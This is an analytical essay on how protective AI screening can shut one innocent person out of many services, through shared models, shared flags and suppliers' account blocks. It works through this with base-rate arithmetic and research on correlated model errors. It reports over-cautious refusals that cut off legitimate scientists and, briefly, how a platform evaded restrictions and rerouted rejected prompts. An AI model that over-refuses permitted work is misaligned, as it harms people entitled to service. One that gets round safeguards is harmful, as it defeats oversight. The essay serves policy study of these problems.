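# Cumulative exclusion: when one protective AI denies the same person across many services

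## What it means for a protective AI to deny a person

A protective AI is an AI system meant to prevent attacks, fraud, catastrophe or other serious harm, and it can refuse people access to services for that purpose. It might screen orders at a laboratory supplier, payments at a bank or questions typed into a chatbot. Cumulative exclusion happens when so many services refuse one person that she can no longer bank, travel, work or communicate, although nobody decided to shut her out. Governments and companies have produced similar results without advanced AI, for instance through no-fly lists and shared fraud databases. An AI system that many services consult could do so faster, with each refusal looking sensible on its own.

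No single protective AI spans many unrelated services today. Several parts that someone could use to build one exist, and AI companies already use some of them.

### Where the idea comes from

The definition has two parts, the protective task and the power to refuse, which have different histories. The idea of a protective task comes partly from *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The essay introduced the label "d/acc", in which "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" stands for several words, chiefly defence, decentralisation and democracy. Buterin wants society to develop technologies that make defending easier than attacking faster, without giving more power to a central authority. He credits the defensive part to differential technology development, an older idea from effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the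 most good).

He argues that defence does more than save lives. Places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, can have loose, local government. More relevant here is his claim that good defence reduces the need to pursue individuals. A more secure internet leaves less reason to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker, and a country that can make vaccines faster has less need to go after people who spread a disease.

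In the essay, Buterin praises tools that protect people without "centralized choke points that impose their own definitions of who is good and bad". In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he sets the goal of staying safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He also mentions debanking, the closing of people's bank accounts, as one of the harms that badly placed liability rules for AI could encourage. A protective AI that decides who may hold an account therefore has the same purpose as d/acc but uses roughly the means that d/acc was meant to avoid.

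Researchers and companies have since taken up the defensive half. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tilting the balance from offence towards defence, often by building AI systems that specialise in defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples such as classifying malware, preventing phishing and detecting anomalies on a large scale. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to help put advanced AI into defenders' hands before strong hacking tools become widely available. Most of this work is about software and pathogens, but an anomaly detector sometimes flags a person behaving unusually, and whoever runs it then has to decide what to do about that person.

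### Four steps, from hardening to action against a person

Defenders' options differ in how far they single people out. Hardening, at the mild end, means making a target harder for anyone to attack, for example by patching software. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the word this way, and lists hardening separately from measures that keep malicious actors away from powerful AI, such as blocking their access to large computing clusters.

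Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a current case. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with strong hacking skills, to scan their own code, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended the project to roughly 150 more organisations, in fields that include power, water and healthcare. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw, the fix stops every attacker who would have used it, and ordinary users have to do little more than install an update. Nobody needs a theory about which users are dangerous. (Anthropic does choose who may use the model, and each partner must meet its security requirements. The millions of people who rely on the patched software face no such test.)

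But hardening is slow. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws such models find. The equivalents in biology, vaccines and cleaner indoor air, take even longer. Buterin concedes that defensive technology does not work in every domain. While gaps remain, a defender has an obvious reason to start refusing requests.

Request-level denial means refusing one action because of its content, whoever asks for it. Business Standard reports an example from May 2026 in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. A classifier, a program that sorts requests by risk, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. An innocent person blocked this way loses one answer. She can explain herself, rephrase the question or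 ask a colleague, and her other requests still go through.

Judging requests by their content is often inconclusive. A legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions, as Tom's Guide notes in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. A patient attacker can also split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks, and a filter that examines each request alone will miss the project. Defenders therefore have a serious reason to consider who is asking.

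Person-level denial means refusing someone because of a judgment about who they are, whatever they ask. To do this, the system must be able to identify the person and remember the judgment. Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the chikungunya request after finding a link to a military research institute and an intermediary platform that got around its regional restrictions. Denial can also be partial. Leong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company restricted some suspicious accounts to older, less capable models.

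Judging people individually can also give some of them more access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted defenders more capable models, and the company wants access to depend on the user's identity, use case and security posture, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). A security researcher who passes the vetting is better off than they would be under a filter that treats everyone alike.

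An innocent person who is wrongly judged is much worse off than one who only has a request blocked. Rephrasing no longer helps, and her harmless requests fail along with the ambiguous one. The judgment can also spread to other services because it is attached to her name, which an airline can use in a way it couldn't use a refused sentence. An attacker may suffer less than she does, because he doesn't need to keep his name. The operator in the chikungunya case later regained access with new identities.

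Acting against a person, such as by freezing her assets or reporting her to the police, goes further than refusing her. The defender takes away something she already has, or alerts someone with greater powers. Anthropic took a mild form of such action when it shared findings from its investigations with government authorities and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate.

The line between denial and action is less clear than these definitions suggest. A bank that declines an application leaves the applicant's money where it was, while a bank that freezes an account keeps money from its owner. A bank that closes an account and sends the customer her balance falls somewhere between the two. Formally it has only stopped dealing with her, but she has lost an account she was using. Many person-level denials are like this because they fall on existing customers.

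| Step | What the defender must know | What an innocent person loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Where the system is weak | Usually some time or convenience, as everyone does |
| Request-level denial | What the request contains | One answer or transaction |
| Person-level denial | Who is asking, and something about them | The whole service |
| Action against a person | Who the person is, and what she owns or whom to tell | Property, liberty or standing with others |

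### Why a refusal looks purely defensive

When a protective AI denies a person, the service only declines to deal with them, much as a shopkeeper might turn away a customer. It doesn't use force or search anyone's home. If the suspicion was right, the service has prevented a harm with little effort, and if not, the customer can go elsewhere.

If one bank refuses a woman an account, she spends an afternoon filling in forms at another. If every bank refuses her on the same grounds, she can no longer receive wages in the ordinary way, even though the first bank has behaved identically in both cases. The harm it does depends on how many other banks refuse her, which its own file on her won't show. Many refusals together can thus have the effect of a sanction, although no single refusal is one. Whether they should then be called a blacklist needs a separate test.

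Defenders of cumulative exclusion can fairly reply that someone who really is building a weapon should be refused everywhere, since one laboratory supplier's refusal achieves little if the next supplier ships the order. Their case therefore depends largely on how often the AI's judgment is correct.

A false positive is an innocent person judged to be a threat. The share of flagged people who are false positives depends on the system's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of real threats among everyone it screens. When threats are rare, most of the people flagged are innocent, even if the system is accurate.

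Suppose a system screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. It catches 99 of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in every thousand innocent people. That is still about 10,000 innocent people, so about 99% of the people it flags are innocent. Even if it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would still flag about as many innocent people as attackers.

The figures would look better for ordinary fraud, which is far more common than bioterrorism, because the ratio gets worse as the harm gets rarer, other things being equal. The ratio can also be hard to measure. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers it blocked meant harm, and a company that never learns whether the people it refuses meant harm cannot count its false positives.

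### The microbiologist and the ten services

Suppose a freelance microbiologist who advises a maker of hospital air filters asks an AI assistant how long a certain virus stays infectious in dry air. Her client needs the answer to set a fan speed, but someone planning to release the virus might want it too. A protective AI used by ten services reads the question, finds no employer or university attached to her name, and marks her as a possible biological threat.

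| Service | What it refuses her | The reason in its file |
|---|---|---|
| DNA supplier | An order of synthetic DNA | Nobody can recall the material after delivery |
| AI assistant | Any further use | Her next questions might complete a dangerous project |
| Cloud host | Storage and computing | Her gene-analysis software could serve a weapons project |
| Job platform | Her profile | Clients would let her into their laboratories |
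| Airline | A booking | A small chance of a pathogen in a full cabin outweighs one fare |
| Payment processor | Card payments from clients | The money might buy dangerous materials |
| Bank | Her current account | Monitoring a suspicious account costs more than it earns |
| Landlord | A flat | A home laboratory would endanger the neighbours |
| Phone company | A new contract | A fresh number would help her pass identity checks elsewhere |
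| Email provider | Her mailbox | She might use it to reach suppliers or accomplices |

The reasons are not equally good. The DNA supplier sells something that could become part of a weapon, whereas the email provider is guarding against messages that an attacker could send from any other mailbox. Still, a reviewer who saw only one of these files would probably let the refusal stand. The file weighs a possible mass killing against a single lost customer, and does not mention the fan speed or the other nine services.

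This example is a projection. No such shared system exists, and the table's reasons were invented to be plausible. The microbiologist gives less cause for suspicion than the people in Anthropic's published cases, some of whom hid their location or the purpose of their work. One of them exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. A system that flagged her for a single question would be acting on less evidence than there was in any of those cases.

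The components already exist, though. AI companies run classifiers that block requests, ban or downgrade accounts, grant access by identity and share findings with one another. They have also begun to organise with other industries. In August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, whose signatories include Citi, Visa, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google, Deutsche Telekom and the credit bureau TransUnion. At least one company from six of the ten kinds of service in the table signed it. The signatories mostly want organisations to fix weaknesses and to "share threat intelligence and tested playbooks", as CBS News quotes the letter in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*. CBS News does not describe any request for a shared register of people to refuse.

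## How one judgment reaches many services

A shared list is only one way that all ten services could come to refuse the microbiologist. They could also put her details to the same AI model, or one service could treat another's refusal as evidence against her. Or a supplier that several of them depend on could cut her off, whatever the services themselves think of her. In each case she would see a similar run of refusals with little explanation, but the mistake would be in a different place and a different party would have to correct it.

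### Many services ask the same model

A bank sends an AI model what it knows about an applicant, such as her occupation and recent payments, and asks how likely she is to be dangerous. The model returns a score, and the bank refuses anyone whose score is above a threshold. An airline and a landlord do the same, using the same model and their own files. The three share no information about her, and none of them knows that the others have asked.

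The bank would see a microbiologist with no employer who buys from laboratory suppliers, and that might be enough for a refusal even if the bank never sees her question about dry air. A model given similar facts tends to give similar answers, so if it overrates the danger of freelance biologists once, it will probably do so at every service that consults it. This leads to correlated denial, in which refusals at different services tend to fall on the same people because the refusals share a cause. The correlation may be only partial, since services send different facts and set their own thresholds. A DNA supplier might refuse at a score that a landlord would ignore.

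If the bank overrules the model and opens her account, nothing changes at the airline. She could attach a letter from the filter company explaining the fan speed, but she would have to get it into all ten files. A more lasting remedy is for the developer to correct the model, which would clear her and everyone like her at every service, without anyone needing to know her name. But the developer would first have to notice the pattern, and one woman's complaint to her bank is unlikely to reveal it. The error could also return in a later version of the model.

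In the documented examples of this route, the AI refuses requests rather than people. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic's recent models restrict a wide range of "dual-use" biology questions, meaning those whose answers could help either medicine or weapons. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on such a model would normally inherit the restriction, as would any competitor using the same model. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Anthropic erred on the side of caution in ambiguous biology cases because missing a real threat could do so much harm. That choice is defensible for one company, but when many products run on its model, a scientist has fewer services that will answer her question.

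She can still try a different model, but that only helps if it reaches a different judgment. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the intermediary platform in the chikungunya case automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model.

### Services read a common list

With a list, one party makes the judgment and the others look it up. For example, an AI company might list the microbiologist as a possible biological threat. The entry is a shared flag, a mark of suspicion that others can see. When she applies for a flat, the landlord's software finds a match and refuses her without assessing her itself.

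A list usually carries less information than the judgment behind it. An AI company may have thought a user was probably harmless but worth watching, and may have kept the whole conversation, but a landlord who checks the list sees only her name and a category. Scripps News reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 distinct research efforts that might be concerning, without knowing what the people behind them intended. A service that refused everyone on a list of those researchers would be treating unresolved cases as settled.

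Whoever keeps the list must delete the entry to clear her. Services that store their own copies must then update them, and any that have already closed her account must decide to reopen it. Improving the AI company's model wouldn't help, because the entry would stay on the list even after the model that produced it was replaced.

No-fly lists and shared fraud databases already work roughly like this. Among AI companies, the closest arrangement is an agreement between the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to the models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives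 "potential threat actors" as an example of information about threats. The permitted uses include "threat actor profiling", solely for safety and security purposes. So the agreement could cover information about particular people or groups.

But the Frontier Model Forum defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation" of frontier models. A microbiologist who asks a question through her own account has attempted neither, so on a plain reading she falls outside the definition, unless someone takes her rephrased questions for an attempt to get around the safeguards. Members also seem to have shared mostly technical information so far. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

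The best-reported use of the channel is to combat model copying. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* adds that OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

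Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that the company attributed to three rival Chinese developers. The company claims to have traced some of these accounts to specific researchers at one of the developers, DeepSeek. Anthropic was also sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. In security work, an indicator is usually something like an internet address or a payment method, so it can catch a bystander who happens to share it.

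By September 2026, the sharing covered Anthropic's findings on the biology cases as well as copying, Fox Business reports. Publicly, the company called the people involved "working scientists" and said that identifying them could expose them to harm, according to Vanguard's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026). None of these accounts makes clear whether the other laboratories privately received names, and none describes a list of banned users that companies check before accepting a customer.

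Companies can also share descriptions of suspicious behaviour without names. Anthropic hopes the case studies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) will help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Leaving out names protects the scientists in those cases from a name check, but it does less for the microbiologist, who was in none of them. If a second company builds a detector from a description such as "virus questions from someone with no stated affiliation", it could flag her even though nobody there has heard of her. The company would then have to narrow the description, because deleting her name from a list would have no effect.

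The Forum plans to extend its sharing to other frontier AI companies and is exploring arrangements with governments. Its director told a congressional subcommittee that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Legal uncertainty may therefore partly limit sharing now. Lawmakers could reduce that uncertainty for good security reasons without anyone considering the effects on people who appear in the shared material.

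### One service counts another's refusal as evidence

A bank learns that a DNA supplier has turned the microbiologist away. The bank has no laboratory expertise and hasn't seen the conversation, so it takes the refusal as a sign that something may be wrong and refuses her too. The landlord checks with both, finds two refusals and adds a third, so the payment processor finds three. The refusals accumulate even though no model has misjudged her more than once and nobody has put her on a list.

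The bank can reasonably give some weight to the supplier's judgment. Problems start when later services count that judgment again each time someone repeats it.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 people is a real threat, and the supplier's system is 50 times as likely to flag a threat as to flag an innocent person. Before a person is flagged, the odds that she is a threat are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, a flag multiplies these odds by 50. A second flag multiplies them by 50 again only if it is independent of the first, meaning that an innocent person flagged by one system is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the next, and likewise for real threats.

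| Evidence against her | Odds that she is a threat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| One flag | 50 to 9,999 | About 0.5% |
| Two independent flags | 2,500 to 9,999 | About 20% |
| Three independent flags | 125,000 to 9,999 | About 93% |
| Three copies of one flag | 50 to 9,999 | About 0.5% |

In a population of a million people, 100 of them threats, a system that flags half of the threats and 1% of everyone else would flag 50 threats and 9,999 innocent people. If two more systems of the same quality judged everyone afresh, and their errors were unrelated, only about one innocent person would get all three flags, along with 12 or 13 threats. If the other two systems copied the first, all 9,999 innocent people would get three flags, along with the 50 threats. A payment processor that mistook those three flags for independent findings would think the microbiologist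 was 93% likely to be dangerous, when the probability was still 0.5%.

Real flags often fall between these extremes. Two services might use different models and never communicate, but both flag a person for the same question about dry air. Suppose that, among people the first system flagged, the second also flags 80% of the threats and 40% of the innocent people. The second flag is then only twice as likely for a threat as for an innocent person. It doubles the odds, which raises the probability of a threat from 0.5% to about 1%. The second service made its own assessment, but most of the evidence it used was already reflected in the first flag.

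Outside confirmation can be strong evidence when it rests on separate observations. Anthropic attributed the copying campaigns against it to particular laboratories partly through IP addresses and request metadata. In some cases, industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated the attribution. A partner who noticed the behaviour unprompted would add more evidence than one who looked at an account only because Anthropic had pointed to it, and then found it suspicious.

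The microbiologist might still be refused even if the evidence were counted correctly. A DNA supplier might refuse anyone with a 0.5% chance of planning an attack, and I think many people would want it to. The inflated figure matters more at services with less at stake. A landlord might accept her as a tenant at 0.5% but refuse her at 93%, and a bank that believed the higher figure might well call the police.

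To clear her, the DNA supplier must withdraw its refusal, and every service that relied on it must learn of the withdrawal and stop counting the refusal as evidence against her. To do that, they need the flag's provenance, a record of its source and the evidence behind it. A processor whose file contains only "three previous refusals" cannot tell that two of them were based on the third. The supplier may also miss its own mistake if it reviews her wider record, because it will see that a bank and a landlord have since refused her and may take their refusals as confirmation.

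### A supplier cuts her off from many services

A job platform, a translation app and a laboratory notebook might all run on one company's AI model. If that company refuses to process a person's requests, all three stop working for her, even though the businesses that run them would keep her as a customer.

OpenAI's documentation shows how a supplier can single out a person it has no direct dealings with. OpenAI sells access to its models to developers, who build them into their own products. It asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string of characters that distinguishes one user of a product from another. According to *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, OpenAI may delay a response while it runs extra checks. After a high-confidence violation, it blocks the identifier from its models, and all the user's later requests return an error. The guide currently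 mentions risky or suspicious activity in biology, the microbiologist's field, and in chemistry as grounds for this.

OpenAI also states there that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The guide is worded for GPT-5, an older model, so the practice may have changed. If it hasn't, the block would remain even after someone discovered it was a mistake. The developer could presumably give her a new identifier, but OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and a developer might find it hard to distinguish her from someone trying to evade a block.

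The rules for hacking are milder. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary restrictions on the company's cyber models and acknowledges that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. If a developer has given each user an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Someone who wants access back before a seven-day period ends can contact support. If the developer hasn't assigned identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. One person's suspicious requests can then cut off all her colleagues and every customer of the product.

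Identifiers reduce that collateral damage, which is an argument for using them, but they also give the developer a reason to drop a doubtful user early. OpenAI warns that repeated violations can lead it to cut off a developer's entire organisation, even if the developer uses identifiers. A small company whose product depends on the model has little to gain by defending one microbiologist, so it may remove her after a warning, before OpenAI has reached a firm conclusion about her.

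People who were never under suspicion can lose service because a reseller relayed their requests. Vanguard reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot, one of the Chinese developers Anthropic accuses of copying, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Anthropic in ten days. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told those customers where their requests were going. When a supplier closes such accounts, it stops serving everyone whose requests pass through them, including people who may never have heard of the supplier.

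An identifier doesn't necessarily follow a person from one app to another. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and developers choose their own. A developer might use a hash (a scrambled version) of a username or email address, or a temporary session number for someone who hasn't logged in. The same woman can therefore have one identifier in the translation app and another in the laboratory notebook, and a block on the first wouldn't match the second. Two developers who hashed the same email address in exactly the same way would produce the same identifier, but OpenAI's guides don't document blocking across unrelated apps. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so the developer has to send them again for each one.

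These limits could weaken if apps identified their users more firmly. In the same guide, OpenAI suggests that developers generally require users to register and log in. It says that linking to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help, and that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. Each of these steps makes it harder for an attacker to come back under another name, but it would also make it easier to recognise the microbiologist in several apps if the developers or OpenAI decided to compare their records.

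A gateway can send the same identifier to more than one AI company. Gateways sit between an app and several model providers, so that the developer can switch models without rewriting the app. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that its gateway forwards one identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, depending on which of them serves the request. If one model is unavailable and the gateway falls back on another, it forwards the identifier with the new request. Vercel tells developers to use an identifier that contains no personal information.

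So several AI companies can receive the same string for the same user of one app. That would let them match their blocks, but Vercel documents only the forwarding, with each provider acting on its own traffic. For now, this may even help the user, because an app that can switch providers doesn't depend on one company's judgment of her.

A supplier that objects to how someone uses one product can also cut off their access to unrelated ones. In February 2026 Google restricted users who had used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to reach its Gemini models through its coding platform Antigravity. The Indian Express' *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in ‘malicious usage’* (2026) reports that some subscribers complained of also losing linked services, such as Gmail and Workspace accounts, without warning or explanation. Those complaints came from posts on a developer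 forum, and Google had only partly confirmed the restrictions. The dispute was about terms of service and overloaded servers rather than weapons. Varun Mohan, a Google engineer, conceded that some users hadn't known they were breaking the rules and promised them a way to regain access.

Only the supplier can correct its mistake for every product that depends on it. A developer can complain on the microbiologist's behalf or switch suppliers, but that helps her in only one product. She may not know whom to ask, since the error appears in the translation app and she has no contract with the AI's supplier. OpenAI tells users who think a block is mistaken to contact support with the exact safety message, the time and, if available, an identifying number for the request. The app's developer is more likely to have those details than she is. Eligible biology researchers "at approved organizations"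 may also be able to apply for Trusted Access, but she works for herself, which is part of why the AI flagged her.

### When the routes combine

One route can feed another. In a hypothetical case, an AI company's classifier misreads the microbiologist's question, and the company blocks her and passes the finding to a cloud host. The host adds her to its own list of risky customers. Her bank hears that the host has dropped her and closes her account. A phone company that uses bank accounts to check identity then can't sign her up. Most of this chain is a projection. There are documented cases of such classifiers and blocks, and of technical indicators being shared with cloud providers, but there is no public evidence that banks act on any of it.

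If the AI company admits its error and retrains the classifier, the microbiologist's name remains on the cloud host's list. If the host deletes the entry, the bank still has a closed account and a note explaining why. She would have to get the error corrected at each company in the order the flag reached them. If she starts with the bank, whose refusal hurts her most, it can truthfully answer that the cloud host still considers her a risk. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum covers what members may share and how they may use it, and warns against passing on information without context, but it describes no procedure for withdrawing information that turns out to be wrong.

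## What correlation does to errors and to attackers

Ten services can do very different amounts of harm with the same number of mistakes, depending on whether those mistakes fall on the same people. Overlapping mistakes shut some innocent people out of all ten services at once, but without that overlap, an attacker who fails at one service can usually succeed at another. A calculation with invented figures shows how large both effects can be.

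Suppose ten services offer something people need, such as bank accounts, and 50 million innocent people might apply to them. Each service runs a check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people and catches 90% of attackers. An innocent person is in serious trouble only if all ten refuse her, whereas an attacker needs only one account. Refusal by all or nearly all providers of something a person needs is called systemic exclusion.

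### Four ways to combine ten checks

If each service acts only on its own check, and the checks are independent, an innocent person is left without an account only if all ten wrongly reject her. The probability of that is 0.01 to the tenth power, so it would almost certainly happen to none of the 50 million. But independent checks also help the attacker. The probability that all ten catch him is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so he gets into at least one service about 65% of the time.

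If all ten services send the same facts to one shared model, it makes the same mistakes at every service. The 500,000 people it wrongly flags can't open an account anywhere. The attacker now has one chance instead of ten, and gets in 10% of the time.

In both cases the services make five million wrongful refusals in total. With independent checks, these fall on about 4.8 million people, most of whom are refused once and get an account at the next bank. With the shared model, 500,000 people are refused ten times each.

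Services with independent checks could also pool their results. Under the strictest rule, all ten services refuse anyone flagged by any one of them. Innocent people are then accepted only if all ten checks clear them, and 9.6% of them, about 4.8 million, are refused everywhere. Without pooling, they could have gone to another bank. An attacker gets through only if all ten checks miss him, a one in ten billion chance.

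Under a milder rule, only the service that raised the flag refuses a person with one flag, but all ten refuse a person with two or more. An innocent person has a 90.44% chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting no flags and a 9.14% chance (10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹) of getting exactly one. That leaves about 0.43% of people, or 213,000, with two or more.

| How the services decide | Innocent people whom all ten refuse | Attacker gets in, if all ten check him first | Attacker gets in, if he applies to one at a time |
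|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own independent check | Almost certainly none | 65% | 65% |
| All use one shared model | 500,000 (1%) | 10% | 10% |
| Independent checks, one flag blocks everywhere | About 4.8 million (9.6%) | About 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Independent checks, two flags block everywhere | About 213,000 (0.43%) | About 1 in 110 million | 19% |

The two pooling rules stop nearly all attackers only if all ten services check a person before any of them deals with him. An attacker who applies to one service at a time needs to fool only the first, which he does 10% of the time. The strictest rule then stops no more attackers than the shared model does, and it excludes almost ten times as many innocent people. Under the two-flag rule he gets a second try, which raises his chance of fooling a service to 19%. A bank that accepted him could still close his account when later flags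 arrived, but that helps only if he hasn't already done what he intended.

The table also assumes that the attacker has one identity. If he could return under new ones, as the operator in the chikungunya case did, and the shared model judged each one afresh, ten identities would get him in 65% of the time, just as often as if he faced ten independent services.

Whether the shared model is worth using depends partly on how many attackers there are. At the first section's rate of one per 100,000 people, there would be about 500 attackers alongside these 50 million people. Independent checks would let in about 326 of them and the shared model about 50. The shared model would therefore keep out 276 more attackers but exclude 500,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,800 for each extra attacker. Few people would accept that to prevent card fraud, but many probably would to prevent the release of a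 pandemic virus.

### What happens when flags overlap

If the checks are independent, the two-flag rule excludes fewer than half as many innocent people as the shared model. But the routes described in the previous section all break this assumption.

If the ten services secretly rely on the same model, a person flagged by one is flagged by all ten, and the two-flag rule excludes 500,000 people instead of 213,000. The rule does worse if the services run separate checks but copy one another's flags. A single error at one bank then counts as two flags, so the rule excludes 4.8 million people, the same number as the strictest rule, under which one flag is enough.

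Partial overlap is probably more realistic. Suppose that one million of the 50 million innocent people have unusual traits that any screening system tends to flag, as freelancers who buy laboratory supplies might. Each check flags 40% of this group at random and about 0.2% of everyone else, so its overall false positive rate is still 1%. Of the million, 95% would get at least two flags. The rule would exclude about 960,000 people, nearly twice as many as the single shared model, because an unusual person faces ten partly different checks and is excluded if any two flag her.

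If each of the ten services refused only the people it had flagged itself, just over 100 of the million would be refused by all ten. Most of the damage in this example therefore comes from the pooling rule. The overlap makes that rule look much safer than it is.

Checks can also overlap in which attackers they miss. An attacker with a steady job and no record, for example, may look harmless to every system. If the checks all miss the same attackers, pooling doesn't help, and 10% of attackers get in under any of the four arrangements.

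### How to measure shared failure

Researchers call the shared-model case algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Strictly, the term means that many decision-makers rely on exactly the same algorithm. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of banks that assess credit with the same algorithm, so that an applicant rejected by one bank would be rejected by all.

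Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to systems that are merely similar, for instance because their developers used the same training data. They also proposed a measure of what they call outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker:

homogenization = (share of people whom all the systems fail) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

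The denominator is the share of people whom all the systems would fail if their failures were unrelated. A ratio of 1 means that shared failures are as common as they would be in that case, and a higher ratio means that the systems tend to fail the same people. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 1% of innocent applicants. If their errors were independent, both would refuse 1 in 10,000. If the banks use the same model, both refuse the same 1 in 100, and the ratio is 100.

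Bommasani and colleagues wanted a relative measure so that high average accuracy could not hide the people whom every system fails. Because the measure is relative, it reveals little about how many people that is. In the example with one million odd-looking people, about 100 would fail at all ten services that acted separately, yet the ratio would be around 200 trillion, because independent errors would almost never fall on the same person ten times. A regulator would therefore need the number of excluded people as well as the ratio.

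Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. In one set of experiments, they trained models on German credit records or US census data for tasks such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained some models on the same records and others on separate samples of the same data. Sharing records generally increased homogenization, but the error rates were nearly identical, so an audit of accuracy alone would probably have missed the effect.

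The census experiments also showed more homogenization among individuals than among racial groups, for which the measure stayed close to 1. An audit that compares large groups could therefore easily miss a case like the microbiologist's, in which the systems may repeatedly fail one person because of an unusual combination of facts.

Sharing a large general-purpose model had less consistent effects. When the researchers built classifiers for photographs of faces, the ones trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than the ones built on a common model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The effect also depended on how developers adapted the common model. Ten services built on one company's AI might therefore disagree more than their shared origin suggests, but finding out would require testing their decisions.

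### Evidence from simulated hiring

Two experiments with language models give a better idea of how much supposedly separate systems overlap. Both simulate hiring, not security screening.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated markets of up to 20 firms, all advertising the same job. Each firm picked a model at random, ranked the applicants by that model's scores and interviewed the top quarter. The researchers counted applicants as systemically excluded if no firm interviewed them.

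If 20 firms each rejected 75% of applicants using independent rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the twentieth power). If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. In the simulation, where firms used several models, around 20% got none. Restricting the firms to models from one company, or to each company's latest model, raised that share somewhat, but by much less than putting every firm on the same model.

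Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate. They measured errors more directly with multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so comparing against 33% can make models seem to think more alike than they do. Still, nearly every pair of models exceeded that baseline.

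*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined where in a model's development the agreement arises. The researchers tested two versions of ten openly available models, each from a different developer: a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which has been trained further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model read a vacancy and two short profiles, and chose which applicant to interview. The researchers repeated every comparison 20 times and varied the names and graduation dates to signal race, sex and age.

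An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. If each model had favoured one applicant or the other by an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. Companies normally deploy post-trained models, so the higher figure is more relevant.

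Post-training seems to have increased agreement mainly by making the models better at the task. Their choices depended more on skills and job history, so they more often preferred the same applicant. But they also came to share a bias against older applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for people over 40 and 14.5% for younger people.

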